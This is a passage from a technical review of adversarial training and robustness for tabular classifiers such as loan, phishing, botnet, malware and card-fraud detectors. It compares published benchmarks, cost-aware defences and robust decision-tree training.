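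Raising 1/λ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On the easier handwritten digits of MNIST, the same change raised accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

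They also give an example in which the most robust classifier is useless. A single feature runs from 0 to 1, and the correct class alternates in strips of width ε. A classifier that has learned the strips perfectly makes no errors on clean data, but an attacker can move any row into a neighbouring strip, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The constant classifier is therefore better by the worst-case measure, and TRADES moves towards it as 1/λ grows. If the attacker's budget is large compared with the distance between the classes, a model that gives every row the same answer may minimise the objective.

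There is little evidence on TRADES for tabular data. The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues mentions its use to better balance robustness and accuracy, but the largest controlled comparison does not include it.

### What the benchmark found

For the *Tabular Bench* comparison, Simonetto and colleagues trained five architectures (TabTransformer, RLN, VIME, STG and TabNet) on five datasets (LCLD, URL, WIDS, CTU and a malware dataset of 17,584 programs with 24,222 features). They also tried six ways of adding synthetic rows to every dataset except the malware one, for a total of more than 200 models.

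Simonetto's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (2024), covers the same experiments and describes the training in more detail. PGD alters half of each batch, and the altered and clean halves count equally in the loss. The networks therefore see more clean data than in the original recipe. The formula for the training attack omits the domain constraints, although CAA, the attack used in the final test, satisfies them.

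The table shows robust accuracy under CAA before and after adversarial training, without synthetic data. As before, it covers only the class that an attacker wants to escape.

| Network | LCLD | URL | WIDS | CTU | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9 → 70.3% | 8.9 → 56.7% | 45.9 → 65.1% | 95.3 → 95.3% | 94 → 95% |
| RLN | 0.0 → 63.0% | 10.8 → 56.2% | 60.9 → 66.6% | 94.1 → 97.1% | 94 → 96% |
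| VIME | 2.4 → 10.4% | 49.5 → 69.8% | 50.3 → 52.1% | 40.8 → 94.0% | 95 → 92% |
| STG | 53.6 → 12.1% | 58.0 → 90.0% | 63.8 → 45.2% | 95.3 → 95.1% | 93 → 93% |
| TabNet | 0.4 → 0.0% | 11.0 → 91.8% | 5.3 → 58.4% | 0.0 → 0.2% | 97 → 99% |

(For STG on WIDS with ordinary training, the paper's main table has 50.3%, the same as for VIME. The detailed results give 63.8%, which is probably the correct figure.)

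Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improves robust accuracy in all cases, but their results include several declines, two of them large. CAA barely affected the undefended models on the malware dataset, or three of the networks on CTU, so those results provide almost no evidence about the defence. RLN's score on CTU before adversarial training is also too high, since a longer genetic search reduced it to zero.

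The scores don't measure the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless rows, such as honest customers or legitimate websites, that a model flags. Readers can calculate it from each model's overall accuracy and recall, which are in the appendix.

| Model and dataset | Robust accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| RLN, LCLD | 0.0 → 63.0% | 37 → 39% |
| TabTransformer, LCLD | 7.9 → 70.3% | 38 → 45% |
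| RLN, URL | 10.8 → 56.2% | 6 → 9% |
| TabTransformer, URL | 8.9 → 56.7% | 6 → 8% |
| VIME, URL | 49.5 → 69.8% | 7 → 8% |
| STG, URL | 58.0 → 90.0% | 9 → 22% |
| TabNet, URL | 11.0 → 91.8% | 5 → 59% |

On both datasets, RLN and TabTransformer gain far more from adversarial training than they lose, although TabTransformer rejects noticeably more good borrowers on LCLD. TabNet has the highest robust accuracy on URL but flags more than half of all legitimate addresses, which makes it unusable as a phishing filter. On WIDS, TabNet scores 58.4% but predicts death for almost every patient. Its overall accuracy there is 10.4%, compared with 9% for predicting death for everyone.

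### Why some models collapse

STG's fall on LCLD comes mostly from the model flagging loans less readily after adversarial training, rather than from a loss of robustness. Before any attack, STG detects 66.4% of the bad loans with ordinary training but only 15.6% with adversarial training. Of the loans each model detects, CAA hides 19% from the ordinary model and 22% from the adversarially trained one.

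TabNet is a more extreme case. After adversarial training on LCLD, it labels every loan as good. Its accuracy is still 79.9%, because four in five loans are good. Its AUC is 0.656, compared with 0.722 after ordinary training and 0.5 for a model that has learned nothing. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad loan gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. The contrast is sharper on CTU, where TabNet's detection rate falls from 96.1% to 0.2% but its AUC falls only from 0.996 to 0.978.

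These networks still partly separate the classes, but nearly all their scores have moved to one side of the decision threshold. A new threshold would restore some detection. The benchmark tests each model at a single threshold, so it is unknown how much of that detection would survive CAA.

Simonetto and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapse in the synthetic data. They measured collapse by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that gives every row the same answer. On LCLD, they attributed the collapse to two of the generators, WGAN and GOGGLE, and compared WGAN's rows with those from TableGAN and CTGAN, which they considered healthy. They found no revealing difference in the distributions of the main features, and a classifier trained to tell WGAN's rows from TableGAN's did no better than chance. They concluded that no evident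 property of the synthetic rows explains the collapse.

The detailed results suggest a different explanation, that the problem lies in how TabNet reacts to any change in its training data, including adversarial training. On LCLD, TabNet has a coefficient of 0.262 with ordinary training and no synthetic data. In all 13 other combinations of training method and synthetic data, including those with the "healthy" generators, its coefficient is 0.031 or less. The other four networks, trained on the same WGAN rows, have coefficients between 0.21 and 0.25.

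One possible mechanism is batch normalisation, a step in TabNet that rescales values inside the network using averages collected during training. If half of the training rows are altered or synthetic, those averages may not suit real rows at test time, and all the scores could shift together. The benchmark does not test this.

RLN and VIME fail more completely on WIDS. When trained adversarially with CTGAN data, both predict death for every patient. Their AUCs are 0.425 and 0.482, no better than guessing, so changing the classification threshold would not fix them.

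### What synthetic data adds

Adversarial training has its own form of overfitting, in which the network keeps improving on attacked training rows as training continues but gets worse on attacked rows it has not seen. Studies of images disagree about the remedy. Simonetto cites one that recommends stopping early and another that found substantial gains from combining extra data with other regularisation.

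The benchmark tests the second idea on tables. WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN are generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces rows and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. TVAE compresses rows into a short code and learns to rebuild them, and GOGGLE learns a graph of which features depend on which. Cutmix needs no training and swaps a random half of the features between two rows of the same class. The classifier trains on each real batch together with a synthetic batch of the same size. The attack alters half of each, so a quarter of the training rows are real and unaltered.

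On LCLD, the robust accuracy of the four networks other than TabNet after adversarial training was as follows.

| Synthetic data | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 63.0% | 10.4% | 12.1% |
| Cutmix | 71.0% | 47.0% | 52.9% | 36.2% |
| CTGAN | 78.5% | 54.3% | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| TVAE | 66.5% | 64.3% | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| TableGAN | 56.4% | 47.9% | 53.7% | 60.1% |
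| WGAN | 62.8% | 40.2% | 53.0% | 59.7% |
| GOGGLE | 60.5% | 32.0% | 53.2% | 68.2% |

CTGAN has the highest score in three of the four columns, but it makes the networks more likely to flag a loan, with false-alarm rates between 46% and 58%. With TVAE, those rates are between 38% and 40%, close to those of the undefended models, so TVAE is the better choice for a lender who wants to keep good customers. TVAE raises VIME's robust accuracy from 10.4% to 66.1% while false alarms rise from 35% to 39%, and it reverses STG's collapse. TabTransformer and RLN were already doing well and gain little or nothing from it.

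The order changes on URL. TabTransformer scores highest with CTGAN data (66.0%), RLN and VIME with GOGGLE data (66.1% and 73.7%), and STG and TabNet with no synthetic data. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the task. They also report that Cutmix is best most often, in 7 of 20 combinations of network and dataset, but their detailed results show that it doesn't have the highest robust accuracy after adversarial training in any of the 20.

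No method is best in every case, partly because each one changes how often a network flags an input, and the size of that change varies with the data. Before any attack, STG with adversarial training detects 83% of bad loans when trained with CTGAN data and 37% when trained with Cutmix. This difference favors CTGAN in any score that covers only bad loans, regardless of its effect on robustness.

The same problem affects the claim that synthetic data improve adversarial training in general. Simonetto compares adversarial training alone with the best combination of adversarial training and synthetic data for each network and dataset, and the combination wins in 18 of 20 cases. In six of those 18, its robust accuracy is exactly 100% because the model flags every row, or very nearly every row. Some of the other gains come from models that have not collapsed. On WIDS, TVAE raises the robust accuracy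 of RLN from 66.6% to 71.1% and that of VIME from 52.1% to 61.8%.

Synthetic data do not replace adversarial training. On LCLD, without adversarial training, none of the six synthetic-data methods raises the robust accuracy of TabTransformer, RLN or VIME above 10.1%. The methods help more on URL, where GOGGLE data alone raise STG from 58.0% to 74.5%. Every method also raises TabNet there from 11.0% to at least 87.8%, but with false-alarm rates from 18% to 77%.

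### Clean accuracy as a guide to robustness

After adversarial training, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy rises from 0.15 to 0.76 on LCLD, from 0.03 to 0.79 on WIDS, and from 0.19 to 0.70 on URL.

The correlation between accuracy with and without the attack rises after adversarial training mainly because the attack no longer does much damage. The four networks trained with TVAE data on LCLD, for instance, lose between one and three percentage points under CAA, so their two scores are almost the same. The higher correlation therefore does not show that better classifiers are also more robust after adversarial training. Higher clean accuracy does not necessarily mean a better classifier here either, because it is again the share of one class that a model detects, and a model can raise it by flagging more of everything.

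### Larger budgets

A defence may fail against an attacker with more time or more freedom than the one it was trained against. Simonetto and colleagues tested this by raising the number of gradient steps from 10 to 100, the number of generations in the genetic search from 100 to 1,000, and the perturbation limit ε from 0.5 to 5. On the URL dataset, the best models with both adversarial training and synthetic data held up well against the longer attacks. For TabTransformer, RLN and VIME, they also remained more robust than models with adversarial training alone.

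At ε = 5, TabNet's robust accuracy stayed above 40% with synthetic data and fell to 0% without it. This is a severe test, because a budget of 5 is enough to switch twelve one-hot categories. If an address or a loan application changes that much, its correct label may change too.

These tests vary the strength of one attack but not its design. The conference version of *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy) lists as a limitation the lack of adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence.

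### A test on a bank's own data

Simonetto repeated the experiment at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, on 1,093,587 labelled records that the bank's models classify as accepted or rejected. The attacker tries to make the model accept a record it should reject. Each cell shows the share of such records that the model correctly rejects before and after CAA.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with the best synthetic data |
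|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 74.3 / 43.3% | 75.8 / 75.5% | 77.4 / 74.8% |
| STG | 73.4 / 73.0% | 77.5 / 77.4% | 39.2 / 39.2% |
| TabNet | 78.3 / 26.2% | 0.8 / 0.8% | 0.3 / 0.3% |
| TabTransformer | 23.6 / 19.2% | 13.6 / 10.5% | 72.5 / 70.2% |
| VIME | 73.9 / 8.1% | 72.7 / 1.2% | 74.3 / 31.9% |

RLN also succeeds on the new data, and its Matthews coefficient hardly changes (0.418 before, 0.415 after), so the gain does not come from flagging more records. TabNet collapses again. Other results from the public data do not hold here. TabTransformer, which did very well on LCLD, works only with synthetic data, and VIME becomes easier to fool after adversarial training. STG needs no defence on these records, and the synthetic data harm it.

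The bank's data also show why overall accuracy does not fix the problem with the one-class measure. With ordinary training, STG had an accuracy of 66.2% and caught 74.6% of the records it should reject. With adversarial training and WGAN data, its accuracy was 66.3%, but it caught only 11.5% of those records.

### Newer models and the leaderboard

The five networks in the benchmark are several years old. Later studies cover other models, but their results are hard to compare with the benchmark's. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares a fully connected network with kernel machines, which predict from a new row's similarity to the training rows. Under CaFA, an attack that respects constraints inferred from the data, the kernel machines were more robust on phishing and bank-marketing data, and the network was more robust on Adult, an income dataset. The study compares types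 of model, not defences. It also counts only the rows that remain valid after the attack, which may differ between models.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tests the defence on loans between private individuals, and its results look excellent. A transformer trained on FGSM or PGD examples reached an AUC of up to 0.980 on attacked loans, and a simpler neural network reached 0.952 to 0.959. Training on either attack protected almost equally well against the other.

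The result for logistic regression gives reason for doubt. Its AUC is 0.904 on unaltered loans without any defence, but at least 0.947 on attacked loans after adversarial training, even though an attack should make loans harder to classify. A likely explanation is that the alterations reveal the labels. In the linear example above, the attacker subtracts 0.3 from both features of a positive row and would add 0.3 to both features of a negative one. If the altered rows are computed once, against a fixed model, another model can learn to infer the label from the direction of the shift. It would then do very well on those rows but might still fail against an attacker who targets it directly.

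The benchmark's public leaderboard has a different weakness. It can rank a model whose alarms are mostly false above one whose alarms are mostly real. In the first published snapshot, from June 2024, the top STG model on CTU uses adversarial training and synthetic data from TVAE. It detects 98.3% of botnet connections under CAA, but only one in 79 of its alarms is real. STG with ordinary training and no synthetic data ranks lower, with 95.3% detected, although 98% of its alarms are real.

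## Should the training attacks obey the rules of the data and the attacker's costs?

Adversarial training needs many altered rows, and rows that could really occur are slow to generate. PGD alters the features of a Windows malware file in about 0.002 seconds. AIMED, a genetic search that edits the file itself and runs each version in a sandbox to check that it still works, takes 45 seconds, so one training pass over 100,000 files would take 52 days. If impossible rows make a model just as robust, a defender doesn't need to generate realistic ones.

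Two studies by overlapping teams differ on whether training attacks need to be realistic. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, found that training on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, gave complete protection in one domain and none in another. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, an early version of the work on CAA, concluded that training on unconstrained examples is enough for tabular models.

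### Where cheap examples worked and where they failed

Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened each model once with examples that took little compute to generate and once with a realistic attack, then tested both versions against the realistic attack. For botnet traffic, they trained a neural network and used FENCE as the realistic attack. FENCE is a gradient attack that changes related features together so that the traffic record stays valid. Every FENCE example met the known constraints, and no PGD example did. For malware, they used a random forest, with AIMED as the realistic attack. They also tried MOEVA with and without its constraints.

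| Examples used for hardening | Botnet rows detected under FENCE | Malware detected under AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 76.3% |
| PGD | 100% | 76.8% |
| MOEVA, no constraints | not tested | 75.4% |
| MOEVA, with constraints | not tested | 75.8% |
| The realistic attack itself | 100% | 95.2% |

The botnet column shows results for Neris, one of three botnets in the study. Detection of the other two rose from 85% and 71% to 100% with either kind of training. PGD training also reduced performance on unaltered traffic less than FENCE training did. On the Virut botnet, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 after PGD training and to 0.72 after FENCE training. On malware, raising the number of examples that take little compute to generate from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. In a third test, on text classifiers, training on misspelled words gave some protection against synonym swaps, but less than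 training on synonyms.

The malware result is more surprising, because all the constrained MOEVA examples obeyed the written rules and still did not help. Obeying the rules is evidently not enough if the examples don't resemble what the attacker does. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured this resemblance in several ways. On botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE moved rows in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity between 0.88 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions). On Neris, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. On malware, the similarity between AIMED and each of the faster attacks was only 0.39. MOEVA changed only features that count byte frequencies, whereas AIMED also changed hundreds of others, many related to the functions a program imports.

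The attacks also differed in how far they moved a row. The study measures this as the length of the change divided by the distance from the original row to the nearest row that the model correctly places in the other class. This ratio averaged 0.02 or less for the malware attacks that need little computation and 42 for AIMED. A few extreme files probably inflate AIMED's average. The results table lists a standard deviation of 629 for MOEVA, but that is impossible with an average of 0.02 on so few files, so the value almost certainly belongs to AIMED.

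Two other features of the malware test could have limited how much the PGD examples helped. The examples came from a separate neural network, and the forest was retrained on a fixed set of them, whereas the botnet detector was given new ones throughout training.

### What "sufficient" means

In a 2023 study, Simonetto and colleagues trained TabTransformer, RLN and VIME on unconstrained PGD examples and attacked the trained networks with CAA, which respects the constraints. The results are close to the benchmark figures in the previous section. They show that training on unconstrained examples, which take little compute to generate, helps a great deal. The study did not train any network on constrained examples for comparison, so we don't know whether those would help more.

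Their tests with longer genetic searches are more informative. The table shows the share of the attacked class that RLN still detected under MOEVA, by number of generations and offspring per generation.

| Dataset and training | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 | 200 × 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU, ordinary | 96.4% | 94.0% | 1.0% |
| CTU, adversarial | 97.2% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| LCLD, adversarial | 67.3% | 66.2% | 66.4% |
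| URL, adversarial | 83.4% | 56.3% | 40.3% |

On botnet traffic the protection is real, because it remains under a search that almost completely defeats the undefended network. This supports the result of Dyrmishi and colleagues, who tested only against FENCE. On URL the protection keeps shrinking as the search grows, with no sign in the table that it has stopped.

As with certificates, a model that is correct at every point within distance ε is also correct on the valid rows within that distance, even if it trained on none of those rows. This explains much of the pattern. It doesn't protect the model against attacks that go further than ε, as AIMED apparently did, or when PGD misses the worst points during training.

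Ignoring the rules may reduce accuracy, though. In the linear example of the previous section, with the score 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, lowering both features by 0.3 took the score from 0.6 to −0.15. If a rule fixes the sum of the two features, the attacker can lower one only by raising the other. The best valid move lowers x₁ by 0.3 and raises x₂ by 0.3, which leaves the score positive, at 0.15. The model is already safe on this row, but unconstrained training would keep reducing its reliance on x₁.

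The small size of the training attacks may also explain the weak result on URL. The 2023 study trained with ε = 4/255 and tested with an L2 budget of 0.5. Even if the training limit applies to each feature separately, the total L2 change across the 63 URL features is at most 0.12. CAA could therefore change rows much more than the training attacks could, and a larger training budget might help more than adding the constraints.

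The choice among valid attacks also matters. In their 2021 study, Simonetto and colleagues retrained a neural network for LCLD on valid examples from either CPGD or MOEVA, a stronger search, using equal numbers of examples and the same starting loans. Retraining with CPGD examples gave hardly any protection against MOEVA, which succeeded on 97.5% of loans before retraining and 94.9% after. Retraining with MOEVA's own examples lowered its success rate to 85.2%.

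### Adding rules to the data

The same 2021 study proposed a defence that uses constraints in another way. Constraint augmentation adds columns to the table that depend on existing ones, so that an altered row has more rules to satisfy. For two features with training averages m₁ and m₂, the new column is

e = (x₁ ≥ m₁) XOR (x₂ ≥ m₂)

where XOR is true if exactly one of the two statements is true. Suppose the average loan is $15,000 and the average applicant has ten open accounts. Someone with eight accounts who asks for $16,000 is above one average and below the other, so e = 1. If the request drops to $14,000, both values are below average and e must become 0. An attack that lowers the amount but leaves e at 1 has produced an invalid row.

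Simonetto and colleagues form pairs from the most important features that the attacker can change, and keep the number of pairs below a quarter of the number of features. With 47 features, that would allow five to be paired with one another, which adds ten columns. They then train the model on the data with the new columns included. The next table shows the share of rows on which MOEVA succeeded, so lower is better.

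| Model and dataset | No defence | Adversarial retraining | Added constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LCLD | 97.5% | 82.0% | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| Random forest, LCLD | 41.5% | 3.9% | 19.7% | 0.8% |
| Random forest, URL | 31.9% | 22.1% | 21.0% | 15.9% |
| Random forest, malware | 39.3% | 37.7% | 28.5% | 29.0% |
| Random forest, CTU | 5.4% | 4.7% | 6.6% | 4.7% |

On CTU, the added constraints also cut MOEVA's success against a neural network from 100% to zero. The malware forest is the only case in the table where the added constraints clearly beat retraining.

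These tests already assume that the attacker knows the new columns and their definitions, but MOEVA still has to find a valid value for each new column by trial and error. An attacker could instead recompute e after every change, so that every candidate satisfies the new rules. CAPGD already repairs other derived features in this way.

A real applicant would not have to do this, because the lender computes e from the application and e always matches. The added rule mainly hinders a search algorithm that treats the column as independent. Any protection that remains after recomputation must come from how the model uses the new columns, and the 2021 tests do not separate that effect from the difficulty of the search.

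The distance limit may make the benefit look larger than it is. If the limit counts the new columns, switching e from 0 to 1 uses a whole unit of L2 distance. With ε below 1, the attacker could then move a feature across its average only if the other feature in the pair crossed too, but a person filling in the form faces no such limit.

### Replacing distance with money

Constraints determine which rows are possible, but an attacker also has to decide which are worth making. Most definitions leave this out. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), for example, looks for the smallest L2 change that fools the model and satisfies the constraints. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, put prices on the changes instead. An attacker with a fixed budget ε can make any change whose cost c(x, x′) is at most ε. An attacker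 who wants a profit compares the cost with the gain g(x), and goes ahead only if

g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

where τ is the smallest acceptable profit.

Their fraud dataset, IEEECIS, contains about 600,000 card transactions. They price a change of device at $0.10, a new email domain at $0.20 and a different type of card at $20, and they count the transaction amount as the gain. Suppose a detector flags two fraudulent payments, one of $15 and one of $200, and only a different type of card would get either through.

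| Payment | Cost of evasion | Profit | Most the attacker would spend if τ = 0 | If τ = $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $20 | −$5 | $15 | $0 |
| $200 | $20 | $180 | $200 | $150 |

The attacker can evade detection in both cases, but would lose money on the smaller payment. A defence with a single budget cannot make this distinction. At ε = $10 it ignores the card change on both payments, and at ε = $30 it gives up accuracy to protect the smaller payment, which is not worth disguising. The utility version gives each row its own budget, g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative.

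The search that Kireev and colleagues use as an attack changes one feature at a time, choosing the change that moves the score furthest per dollar. It needs thousands of model queries for each example, which is too slow for training. They therefore train on a relaxed version of the problem that PGD can solve:

1. Encode each category as a one-hot vector and let its entries take fractional values. Moving from "Android" (1, 0) halfway to "iPhone" (0.5, 0.5) costs half the price of the switch, or $0.05.
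2. Take a gradient step on all the features.
3. If the total cost exceeds the row's budget, move to the nearest point that the attacker can afford. Raising a number can have a different price from lowering it.
4. Repeat, then update the network on the result.

Most of the training rows are impossible, because they describe things like a device that is half Android and half iPhone. But the relaxed cost is never higher than the true cost, so the region PGD searches contains every change within the attacker's budget.

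Without a defence, the attack on TabNet succeeded for nearly every transaction and made an average profit of $125. Kireev and colleagues compare the defended networks with a model that ignores every feature the attacker can change. Attacks within the threat model cannot change its predictions, so a defended network is useful only if it is more accurate than that model.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy without the changeable features |
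|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS (card fraud) | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| HomeCredit (loan default) | 68.0% | 55.6% |
| TwitterBot (automated accounts) | 77.5% | 77.3% |

On TwitterBot, dropping the features barely lowered accuracy, so other defences had no room to improve on it. On IEEECIS, training against attacks with a fixed budget of $30 lowered accuracy so much that dropping the features was the better choice. Training with smaller budgets kept the model useful but protected it only against attackers who spent no more than the assumed budget.

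The two kinds of training differed most clearly on HomeCredit, where the attacker's gain is the size of the loan. Fixed-budget training did little against an attacker who wanted profit, and with ε = $4,000 it increased the attacker's profit. Utility training with τ = $1 million cut the attack's success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy. It was also about as robust as fixed-budget training against attackers with a fixed budget, so Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the attacker's aim is unknown.

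The defender has to estimate both the attacker's costs and the attacker's gains. If the cost estimates are too low, the model is still protected but loses some accuracy. If they are too high, the model is left unprotected against some attacks. The experiments treat the changeable features as independent, so they don't test costs together with rules that link features, such as the instalment formula.

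### Training on categories

A gradient step cannot turn one category into another. *DeepTrust* handles this by flipping entries, and step 1 above is another way around it. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) converts the search for the best combination of categories into a continuous problem that gradient methods can solve. It also adapts ordinary adversarial training and TRADES to categorical data, and reports that the adaptation is easy. Solving the continuous problem is faster than searching the combinations directly, because their number grows quickly with the number of columns. Ten columns with five categories each already give almost ten million possible rows.

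A relaxation does not by itself keep the categories consistent with one another. For instance, a card's issuer and its security-code result may be related, so a method that changes them separately can produce a card that doesn't exist.

### Prices in decision trees

Tree training can account for the attacker's costs without gradients. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. (This is Yizheng Chen, not the Hongge Chen of the other tree papers.) Each rating sets how far the attacker can move the feature in that direction, so the reachable region is a box that can extend further from the original point on one side than on the other. When building a tree, the algorithm scores each possible split as if the attacker had moved the rows that can cross its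 threshold in whatever way does the most damage.

They tested this on links in Twitter spam, with 25 features. Removing hashtags costs a spammer almost nothing. Raising the number of servers that host the final page is expensive because it means renting more machines from companies that tolerate abuse. They measured the result by finding the cheapest successful evasion with the solver of Kantchelian and colleagues. Every feature is scaled from 0 to 1, and one unit of change costs 1 for a negligible-cost feature, 2 for a low-cost feature and 4 for a medium-cost feature. The attack may not change high-cost features.

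| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Same limit for all features, 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| Same limit for all features, 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 |
| Same limit for all features, 0.10 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Cost-based limits, 0.03 to 0.09 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |
| Cost-based limits, 0 to 0.12 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
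| Cost-based limits, 0 to 0.16 | 94.5% | 5.9% | 0.109 |

Evasion is 10.6 times as expensive against the second cost-based model as against an ordinarily trained one. The first is better on every count than the model with a uniform limit of 0.03. The table only partly supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that cost-based limits give both stronger robustness and higher accuracy. At 94.5% accuracy, the uniform limit makes evasion more expensive (0.133 against 0.109), although it raises more false alarms. The case for cost-based limits is strongest when a company cannot give up much accuracy.

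The models with uniform limits were also trained with an older algorithm. When Chen and colleagues gave both algorithms uniform limits on other datasets, their own increased the distance needed to evade boosted trees by an average of 25% over the older one. Some of the advantage on Twitter may therefore come from the newer algorithm rather than the cost-based limits.

### Altering the raw transaction

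A fraudster controls a payment, but the detector mostly reads columns that the bank computes from it, such as the card's spending over the past hour. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) built a training loop that accounts for this at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The attack alters only the payment's raw fields, and the system then calculates how the computed columns change.

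Some updates can be computed exactly. If a card has spent $1,200 in the past hour, including the current $100 payment, reducing that payment to $50 lowers the total to $1,150. Moving a payment to another time is harder, because each time window then covers different earlier payments. Recomputing every window during training would be too slow, so the system estimates the new values. For busy groups, such as all payments to a large shop, it looks up the average for the new hour. For small groups, such as one card's payments, it uses regression models trained on exact recalculations. Melo and colleagues dropped the columns that these models estimated badly, after checking that the detector did not need them.

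The attack changes categories in realistic groups. For example, to simulate a fraudster switching cards, it replaces all the card's details with those of another card in the data. After interviewing fraud experts, the team set the following costs, on a scale where making every change to its full extent costs 100.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
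| Time of payment | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, other details kept | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

The loop begins with an ordinary boosted-tree model. It attacks a sample of the fraudulent payments in the training data (5% in the final experiments) and leaves legitimate payments unchanged. For each sampled payment, it tries the possible changes to every field and keeps the one that lowers the fraud score most. It then adds the altered payments to the training data, grows more trees, attacks the new model and repeats until performance under attack stops improving.

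Melo and colleagues used data from a payment network, covering about 34 million transactions made without the physical card, 1.2% of them fraudulent. Their detector used about 250 computed features. They trained on the first ten weeks, tuned on the next four and tested on the last six. They measured the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate of 1%, since a bank cannot investigate many more alerts than that. A model can't score well on this measure by flagging everything, as it can on robust accuracy for one class.

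The undefended model lost about 30% of its performance under moderate attacks and did no better than guessing under the most aggressive ones. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but reduced performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%. A model trained with a budget of 30, too small to allow any change of card, resisted small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets.

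The test attacks used the same kinds of change and the same costs as the training attacks, so a fraudster who finds a cheaper method might do better. Melo and colleagues show that training on realistic attacks is practical on a large payment system. However, they did not train a second model on changes made directly to the computed columns, so their results don't show how much of the protection this simpler training would have provided.

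## How can a single decision tree be trained to resist changes?

Adversarial training changes only the rows a model learns from, but with a decision tree, one can change the learning algorithm instead. Training a tree means repeatedly choosing a feature and a threshold. To make the tree robust, the algorithm evaluates each choice on the rows as they would be after the attacker has moved them.

Ordinary training works from the root down. At each node the algorithm tries every feature and every threshold, keeps the split that separates the classes best, and repeats the process on both sides. It never revises an earlier split, which is why computer scientists call it greedy. The usual measure of separation is Gini impurity. For a group of rows in which a share p is benign and the rest malicious,

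Gini = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

The impurity is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. A split's score is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by the number of rows in each, and lower scores are better.

This score depends only on which side of the threshold each row falls, not on how far away it is, so a split can have a perfect score even if a tiny change would move half the malicious rows across. Many programs put the threshold midway between the nearest rows on either side, but that doesn't help when the gap is smaller than the change an attacker can make.

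### Ten rows and two splits

Suppose we have ten web addresses, five benign and five malicious, each described by two features on a scale from 0 to 1. A phisher can change each feature of a malicious address by up to 0.1. The benign addresses stay fixed because their owners have no reason to change them.

| Class | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.44, 0.45, 0.46, 0.47, 0.48 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.80 |
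| Malicious | 0.52, 0.53, 0.54, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 |

Split A divides the rows at 0.50 on feature 1, and split B at 0.50 on feature 2.

| | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|
| Left side | 5 benign | 4 benign, 1 malicious |
| Right side | 5 malicious | 1 benign, 4 malicious |
| Impurity, no attack | 0 | 0.32 |
| Malicious rows that can cross | 3 | 0 |
| Worst-case impurity | 0.375 | 0.32 |
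| Accuracy, no attack | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| Accuracy under attack | 7/10 | 8/10 |

Split A separates the classes perfectly until the phisher acts. The phisher can move three malicious rows to the left side, which would then hold five benign and three malicious rows and have an impurity of 1 − (5/8)² − (3/8)², or about 0.469. That side has eight of the ten rows and the other side is pure, so split A's score becomes 0.8 × 0.469 = 0.375. No rows can cross split B, so its score stays at 0.32.

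Ordinary training picks A, because 0 is less than 0.32. Training on the worst case picks B, because 0.32 is less than 0.375. Compared with A, B gets two fewer unaltered rows right but one more right under attack. No other threshold on feature 1 would avoid this trade-off. To keep all five malicious rows from reaching the left side, the threshold would have to be below 0.42, which would put every benign row on the right as well.

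### Scoring a split by its worst case

In 2019, Chen and colleagues (Hongge Chen's team) turned this idea into a training algorithm. For each candidate split they collect the ambiguous rows, those within ε of the threshold on the feature in question. Only these can change sides, and changes to other features make no difference to this split. If S is a score for which higher is better, the algorithm picks the feature j and threshold η with the highest value of

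RS(j, η) = the minimum, over the attacker's moves, of S(j, η)

The minimum is hard to compute. Each ambiguous row can go left or right, so 20 such rows allow about a million arrangements, and training has to score many candidate splits.

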